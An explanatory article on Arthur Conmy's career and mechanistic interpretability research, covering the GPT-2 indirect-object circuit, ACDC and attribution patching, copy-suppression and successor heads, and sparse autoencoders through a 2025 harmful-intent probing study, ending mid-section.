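# Arthur Conmy's work on circuits and sparse autoencoders, and his views on interpretability for AI safety

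## Who Arthur Conmy is, and the first circuit he helped to map

Arthur Conmy is an AI safety researcher who became known for his work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal components. He is best known for ACDC, a 2023 method that automates part of that work, and for Google DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal numbers into recognisable concepts. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods on a practical task, and they argued for judging interpretability by its results on such tasks. His first work in the field was a 2022 paper about how one small language model completes one kind of sentence.

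Conmy studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2019 to 2022, with a software internship at Meta in 2021. He then joined Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, and stayed into 2023. For the rest of that year, his older biography lists independent research, an internship at the AI company Conjecture, and MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), where established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety. Later in 2023 he became a research engineer at Google DeepMind. He left in June 2026 for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to work on aligning models during training. The common description of him as a DeepMind researcher, which still appears on his own website, is out of date. MATS's page on his mentoring, *Arthur Conmy*, now lists him at Anthropic, but another MATS page still listed him at DeepMind in July 2026.

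### Mentoring, and how to read his list of papers

Conmy studied in MATS under Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy*, a grant record from July 2023, lists $52,000 for six months of their work together. By 2025 Conmy was running DeepMind's Applied Interpretability Team under Nanda, according to Nanda's post for prospective applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025). Nanda takes about 32 people into a five-week online phase and about eight of them into twelve weeks of in-person research. They work in pairs, and each pair meets with him for an hour and a half a week.

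Conmy supervises alongside Nanda and also has his own MATS group. The group studies whether interpretability techniques help with safety problems, which includes comparing them with baselines, the simpler methods that a new technique has to beat. He interviews people from Nanda's programme whom Nanda cannot take on. According to an earlier version of his MATS page, he holds a one-hour group meeting each week, meets people individually when something comes up, and likes to stay close to the projects.

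Many papers under his name are therefore mainly the work of people he supervised. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences matter in a model's written reasoning, describes each person's contribution unusually clearly. Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar did the research, engineering and writing, Nanda was the main supervisor, and Conmy proposed one of the three methods and gave feedback. The earlier MATS page credited Conmy with leading this research, which is more credit than the paper gives him. The same page also credited him with leading a second MATS project, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and supervisors are listed at the end, and Conmy is second to last of that paper's seven authors. ML Anthology's *Conmy, Arthur* lists 17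 publications, counting workshop versions separately, and he is first author of one and last author of five.

### The parts of a transformer

The 2022 paper concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. At each token's position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The stream starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position. Twelve layers then read from it and add to it in turn. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, the stream that leaves the layer is

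x + (the summed outputs of the layer's 12 attention heads) + (the output of its MLP).

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to that point, which produces weights that add up to one. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then takes a "value" vector from each position, averages them by weight, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Where a head attends doesn't determine what it copies, so each needs its own evidence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, so it can transform the information there but cannot fetch any from other positions.

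After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a prediction depends on them. They run the model on one sentence and store the activations, then run it on a second sentence and replace one component's activations with the stored ones. The later components compute as usual. If the prediction changes, it depended on something that the component carried. Researchers can't establish this just by looking at where a head attends.

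### The task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns a higher probability to "Mary", the indirect object, than to "John", the subject. A person could reach the same answer by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The team chose the task partly because this simple procedure makes it a favourable case for interpretability.

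They generated sentences from 15 templates, with names drawn from a list of 100, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples the difference averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of examples, but its average probability among all possible tokens was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 79.7%, presumably because the right name there had to be more probable than every other token.

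For patching, the team needed sentences with the same grammar but no obvious answer, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. The team's version, path patching, changes only what reaches a chosen target directly, such as the logits or the queries of a later head, and holds the other heads at their original values. They used it to find the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

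To remove a head altogether, they replaced its output with the average of its outputs over the three-name sentences from the same template. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual value.

### The circuit, from the repeated name to the answer

The signal starts at the second "John", where three Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and detect that the name is a repeat. Another six heads detect the repeat indirectly. Two Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and four Induction Heads at the second "John" then match the name to that copied information. Researchers already knew that induction heads help continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, such a head raises the score of B after the next A. In this circuit, their output instead marks "John" as a repeat and indicates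 where the first one stood. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, the main heads in all three groups again showed the expected attention patterns. One Duplicate Token Head and two of the Induction Heads had blurrier patterns, so the team labelled them "fuzzy".

Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to make its prediction. They attend to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of the heads that come next, so that those heads attend less to "John". The team found two signals in that output: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. To separate them, they patched in the output of these four heads from sentences where the two names in the opening clause had traded places. The name signal was still right, but the position signal now pointed at "Mary". The logit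 difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they scrambled the name signal and left the position alone, the difference fell only to 2.45. Across all six combinations, a simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when random. Position has more than twice the weight of the name. The heads pass along something like a pointer, which gives the location of a word instead of the word itself.

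Three Name Mover Heads produce the answer. With attention to "John" suppressed, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy that name into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the team simulated each head attending perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two more heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of whatever they attend to, including the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Conmy was studying this question with Nanda when he applied for the 2023 grant, and they later published a fuller explanation with other colleagues.

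The team found the last group by accident. When they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They kept the eight strongest and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these behave much like the originals, two copy both names equally, and two follow the subject. The suggested cause, which nobody had tested, is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. The finding is a problem for the whole approach, because removing a part to see what it does can change what the other parts do.

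The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Each matters at only one or two positions in the sentence, so the paper's figure for the circuit's size is much smaller, at 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that published it in 2023, gives 28 heads instead.

### Three tests

A neat story about a network can easily be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set three tests for theirs.

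Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does the task alone. Knocking out every head outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is harder to test than faithfulness. If a model contained two identical circuits, either of which was enough for the task, one alone would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half the mechanism. The team therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage, which should be similar for every choice of heads if the circuit is complete. There were far too many choices to try them all. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups gave small gaps between the two, but a search that picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original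 effect. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not interpret them.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the team looked for a situation in which it affected the result, and every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Some barely met that threshold. For example, two of the backup heads shifted the difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

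A comparison with a cruder circuit shows that the first test proves little. The 13 heads that remain without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than all 26 did. The 26-head circuit did better on completeness when the removed heads were random or made up a whole group, but both circuits failed about equally when the deliberate search picked which heads to remove.

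The team also used the circuit to predict what would make the model fail. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The team acknowledged, however, that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

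### What stayed unexplained

The researchers intervened only on attention heads, but the MLPs clearly matter too. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. The model seemed able to do without any one of the later MLPs, but removing all of them lowered the difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The researchers could not explain what the MLPs contribute, why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, or how the Induction Heads come to supply a position. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, they again found a few heads that drive the output directly, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

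Conmy is the third of the paper's five authors, after Kevin Wang and Alexandre Variengien and before Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt. Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with the first three, and in it he called the result maybe the third well-understood circuit in a real model. The circuit has since become a standard test case, so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it today may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood.

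## Automating the search for circuits, 2023

Wang and colleagues mapped the indirect-object circuit by hand, choosing each patching experiment after seeing the results of the last. Conmy's next paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automated much of this process. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues reviewed several circuit studies done by hand and found the same three steps in each.

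1. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. They choose the units in which to describe the model. These can be as coarse as whole attention heads and MLPs or as fine as single neurons.
3. They patch those units and the connections between them, again and again, to strip away whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only the third step. A person still has to set up the task beforehand and work out afterwards what each surviving component does.

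### How ACDC works

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the output, the attention heads and the MLPs, and each edge connects one component's output to another's input. Because all the components share the residual stream, edges link distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges when each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

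Each prompt has a corrupted partner in which the task is absent, such as a sentence with three unrelated names for the indirect-object task. Removing an edge means replacing the activation that travels along it with its value from the corrupted prompt. To measure the damage, ACDC uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(G, H) = Σ p_G(t) × log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

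Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph, and the sum runs over every possible next token t. The divergence is zero when the two make identical predictions. The algorithm starts with the full graph and a threshold τ, then works from the output back to the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, with all earlier deletions still in place. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than τ, the edge stays deleted; otherwise, the algorithm restores it.

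Suppose a model has an input, an early head A, a later head B and an output, with five edges between them, and τ is set to 0.05.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | delete |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.60 | keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | delete |
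| input → A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | keep |

The remaining circuit runs from input to A to B to output. With τ at 0.01, the edge from A to the output would have stayed. Each deletion caused a loss below the threshold, but the losses added up to 0.05, and a real run makes thousands of deletions.

### Tests against known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC would pick the same edges as people had. They ran it at many thresholds and used the area under the curve (AUC) to summarise the trade-off between finding the right edges and including wrong ones. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. They also adapted two older techniques for comparison. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over the model's components, with a penalty for each one it keeps. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of how much they matter.

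Three of the tasks came from real language models. One was the indirect-object task. Another was "docstring", in which a small four-layer model fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code. The third was "Greater-Than", in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

| Task | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
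| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | task's own | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | task's own | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | task's own | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC came first on all three tasks with KL divergence, but came last on two of them with the metric from the original study, such as the logit difference. The values used for patching mattered just as much. On a tiny transformer built to reverse lists, where the correct circuit is known for certain, ACDC scored 0.200 when patching with corrupted activations and a perfect 1.000 with zeros.

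The paper's best-known result comes from the Greater-Than task. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of them in the circuit that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had mapped by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. That precision is impressive, but the run found only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' own reconstruction of the hand-mapped circuit. The run also used the task's own metric, with which ACDC scored 0.461 across all thresholds, so results at one well-chosen threshold can look much better than the method's overall performance.

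On the indirect-object task, ACDC ran for eight minutes on one A100 GPU and returned nine heads, all of which were among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Other researchers used ACDC to study how GPT-2 Small chooses "he" to follow "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which nobody had worked out by hand. The results suggested a route through the word "is", where few people would have thought to look.

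### Where ACDC fails

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. With the logit difference as its metric, it never found the Negative Name Mover Heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence it found them only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads Wang and colleagues had not listed.

ACDC also handles redundancy poorly. If either of two inputs is enough to produce a result, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the result doesn't change, and then has to keep the second, so the order of testing decides which one appears in the circuit. Order also affected the results on a task about continuing repeated text. Each test is quick, but ACDC needs so many that the larger runs on GPT-2 Small took several hours.

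Conmy and colleagues also warned that the hand-made circuits were unreliable as ground truth, because they probably included some unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones.

They published their code as the Automatic-Circuit-Discovery repository. It works with TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda originally developed. Most machine-learning software is designed for training models, but TransformerLens gives researchers "hooks", points inside the model where they can store, change or replace activations while it runs, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. ACDC needs this access to test each edge.

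### Attribution patching

ACDC runs the model again for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced all those runs with an estimate. Nanda had already proposed attribution patching as a fast approximation to activation patching. Conmy's suggestion was to apply it to edges, and the resulting method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge with activation e and a metric L, it estimates the effect of patching as

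change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

The first factor is how far the activation would move, and the second is the gradient, or how fast the metric changes as the activation starts to move. If an activation were a single number that went from 1 to 3, and the gradient were 0.3, the estimate would be 0.6. Real activations are vectors, so the method multiplies the change by the gradient entry by entry and adds up the results.

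EAP gets the activations for every edge from one run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and all the slopes from a single backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients in training. It then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimates and keeps the top k. EAP needs far less computation than ACDC, but Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that ACDC's computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC makes one test per edge, and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes.

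EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. This is surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. On the docstring task, they correlated weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the true size. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of the worst-estimated edges from clean to corrupted, the metric levelled off partway, which a linear estimate cannot capture. EAP may have scored well partly because the test measured agreement with imperfect hand-made circuits rather than with the true effects.

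EAP also cannot use KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on the rest. This combination beat EAP alone on the docstring task.

### A head that suppresses copying

A list of edges does not show what the components do. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads from the indirect-object circuit behaves on all kinds of text. The head is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero).

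Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. This prediction causes L10H7 to attend back to the earlier "love" and lower its logit, leaving more probability for "war". The researchers found both parts of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, when earlier layers predict a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other.

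To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything in its output except copy suppression and measured the KL divergence from the normal model's predictions. They compared it with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head averaged out)

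The share was 76.9% over a large collection of web text. The researchers still could not predict how strongly the head would act in a given context.

The finding also helps explain why knocking out the Name Mover Heads did so little damage on the indirect-object task. When those heads stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress and stop pushing the right answer down. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name once the Name Movers stop copying it. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of the spare capacity, cannot fully explain it, because copy suppression also appears, more weakly, in models trained without dropout.

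It is less clear why such heads form. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess that the negative heads help prevent confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues thought the heads might equally well form to undo indiscriminate copying by earlier layers.

### Heads that count

Conmy also led a project with three Cambridge researchers on attention heads that move one step along a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested heads on eight such sequences, including numbers, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the score of the next item above that of every other item in the sequence. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models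 with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This was useful evidence that a mechanism from a small model can recur in much larger ones, as researchers who study GPT-2 Small hope.

To see how these heads represent a position in a sequence, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B. They found ten "mod-10 features", directions in the activations that correspond to a number's remainder after division by ten. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "twelve". The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this remainder. Although it was trained only on numerals, it was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

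The researchers could also change the head's output by adding and subtracting features. When they replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the one for 7, the head's top answer among the ordinal words became "eighth". Edits that raised the number worked in 89% of cases for the numerals from 20 to 29, but in only 53% for months. Edits that lowered it mostly failed, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in a way that the mod-10 features don't capture. The method could not steer days or letters. Besides finding successors, the same head helps complete acronyms.

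### What a circuit's score measures

The most important criticism of circuit research concerns how researchers judge the circuits they find. They usually report a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it does the task alone. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices involved in testing this, including whether to patch components or edges, which replacement values to use, and which word positions to patch. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared, which included ACDC and the indirect-object paper, had made the same choices. For instance, Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads with averages.

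When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on existing circuits, the scores often changed considerably. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the method partly defines the task. For example, if the corrupted sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to distinguish the right name from a random name, rather than choose between the two people in the sentence. ACDC's own scores, which ranged from 0.200 to 1.000 on the same tiny model, support the criticism. This doesn't mean that circuits aren't real, but a claim about one means little unless the researchers state which comparison they used.

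Later work has found more ways that a circuit's score can mislead. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies preserve all the outgoing connections of the chosen components instead of only the edges that the search found, which can make a circuit look better than it is. The paper also cites evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict faithfulness, which weakens the 2023 comparisons with hand-made circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes running four methods, including ACDC and EAP, 30 times each per task. Even between circuits of the same size from the same method, the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness.

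A good score also doesn't show what the edges mean. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a method that learns which edges to remove. Its authors scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B using 32 H100 GPUs. They acknowledged that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges and are hard to interpret, and that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly while misrepresenting how the model computes them. By comparison, it took a whole paper to explain about three quarters of what the attention head L10H7 does.

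### Circuit discovery in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since agreed on some common tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that fixes the corrupted partner of every prompt and scores circuits at many sizes, so that one lucky threshold cannot decide the result. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component patched. One of their two scores rewards circuits that do the task well, and the other measures how far f is from 1, so that it also counts components that hurt performance.

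The best method on average was EAP with integrated gradients, a variant of EAP. It computes the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs instead of only at the start, which helps when the metric levels off. On the indirect-object task in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Exact patching of one edge at a time, which EAP approximates, scored 0.49 and was too slow for the larger models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, and that testing edges separately can fail to predict the effect of removing many at once.

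*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a follow-up competition in which the gains came mostly from combining and refining existing methods. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and edge pruning, which raised the performance score for GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can beat the full model by leaving out components that hurt performance. Another team repeated the scoring on resampled data and dropped edges whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative.

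Plain EAP now looks unreliable. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 EAP circuits scored below 0.3 for faithfulness on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than a model with everything patched. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the linear estimate. *MechRL* (2026) trains reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits, and checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size does not reproduce it. Because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods, the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates each circuit in six ways, one of which is to check whether the search finds it again on resampled data.

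All of this work still uses fairly small models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that circuit methods applied directly to a model do not yet scale to frontier models. Researchers instead trace circuits through more interpretable replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, trained to imitate parts of the model. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym could change many of the most active features in these networks, although some of this instability may come from the underlying models.

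## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

The circuits in Conmy's 2023 papers consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, and one head can do several unrelated jobs, such as finding successors and completing acronyms. Neurons inside an MLP looked no easier to interpret, because many respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. At Google DeepMind, Conmy worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers hoped would provide units with one meaning each.

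### Superposition and the standard autoencoder

The leading explanation for the mixed neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the activations, and the directions overlap. For example, three concepts could have directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, the activation measures 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, the activation measures only 0.5 along each of their directions. The scheme works well only when few concepts are active at once, which the hypothesis assumes is usually the case.

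An SAE is meant to recover those directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. For an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is one latent, and there are many more latents than entries in x. Each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents plus a constant. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the latents should stand for. Training minimises

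‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

over billions of tokens of text. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its strength. Researchers then judge the SAE on two numbers: L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and how much worse the language model predicts text when they replace its activations with the reconstructions.

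During training, some latents stop activating altogether, and the usual remedy is to restart these "dead" latents with new values. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ghost grads, an alternative from Anthropic that adds an extra loss term. It did worse than restarting until the team scaled the term by the proportion of dead latents, and even then they saw no strong reason to switch.

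### Shrinkage and two repairs

The L1 penalty also distorts the latents that should be active. Suppose that a latent's true value is 1 and λ is 0.2. Training then minimises

(1 − f)² + 0.2f

The derivative, −2(1 − f) + 0.2, is zero at f = 0.9. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 0.2, while the underestimate has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training settles on the underestimate. With λ at 1, the latent would fall to half its true value. This effect is called shrinkage, and it makes the reconstruction worse without making the SAE sparser.

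Rajamanoharan devised a repair, the Gated SAE, and he and Conmy ran the main experiments. It separates the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of their size:

f = [W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. W_mag is a rescaled copy of W_gate, so the design adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the bracket jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so the penalty acts on the positive part of the number inside it. A third loss term penalizes poor reconstruction from these same values through a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the L1 penalty from distorting the directions.

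Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's open model Gemma-7B. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard ones for the same effect on the model's predictions. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train. When they kept a standard SAE's directions and corrected only the sizes of its latents, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained, which suggests that Gated SAEs do better mainly because they learn better directions. Human raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and their ratings showed no clear difference in interpretability.

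Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the gate with a simpler device. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a latent receives 0.8 when its concept is present and 0.3 from interference when it isn't. An ordinary ReLU can remove the 0.3 only by subtracting at least that much from everything, which shrinks the 0.8 as well. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 0.8 alone. The loss also changes, to

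‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This L0 penalty counts latents and ignores their size, so it causes no shrinkage. The difficulty is that moving θ very slightly almost never changes which latents are active on a given input, so the gradient for θ is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, a small move does change the loss, because a few latents always sit near their thresholds. The researchers therefore used a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient during training. For the count of active latents, it is

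−1/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

with ε set to 0.001. They proved that this amounts to a standard statistical estimate of the gradient of the average loss. In effect, a threshold rises when the latents just above it improve the reconstruction by less than λ charges for them.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions than Gated SAEs at the same L0. They matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latents on each token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the method "a mild improvement". Its one drawback compared with Gated SAEs was that a few latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. The researchers also warned that nobody knew how well their quality measures predicted usefulness for practical tasks.

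### Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), on which Conmy was third author, was an open release of JumpReLU SAEs. Training SAEs on a modern model was too expensive for most researchers outside industry, and earlier work on such models had mostly covered a single layer. The team trained separate SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and also trained SAEs on selected layers of the 27B model. They wanted a complete set so that researchers could trace circuits through latents from one layer to the next, as ACDC had done with heads.

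The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. Together, the 400 SAEs have more than 30 million latents, although many probably overlap. The smallest SAEs have about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. Training took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. For attention, they joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer and trained one SAE on the result, so a latent can represent something that several heads produce together.

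Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing the same to the output of one attention or MLP layer. They thought this was probably because all later layers depend on the stream, whereas a single layer adds only a small part of it.

Steering was an early test of what SAEs could do. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Google DeepMind's 2024 progress update describes how Conmy and Nanda used SAEs to break existing steering vectors into latents. The vectors were highly interpretable, and in some cases a vector rebuilt from chosen latents steered the model better than the original. In other cases they could not get this to work.

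### The harmful-intent test

By early 2025 the team had spent more than a year improving SAEs by measures specific to SAEs. Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, with Conmy as third author, published the results of testing SAEs on downstream tasks, meaning practical tasks that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible on a task of this kind.

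The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which they trained on all of the model's activations at layer 20. They expected the probe to do better than a classifier using only a few SAE latents on data like the training data. They thought the SAE classifier might do better on different kinds of data, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

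The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set 1,014. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with the harmful requests disguised in different ways. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in an alarming text. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

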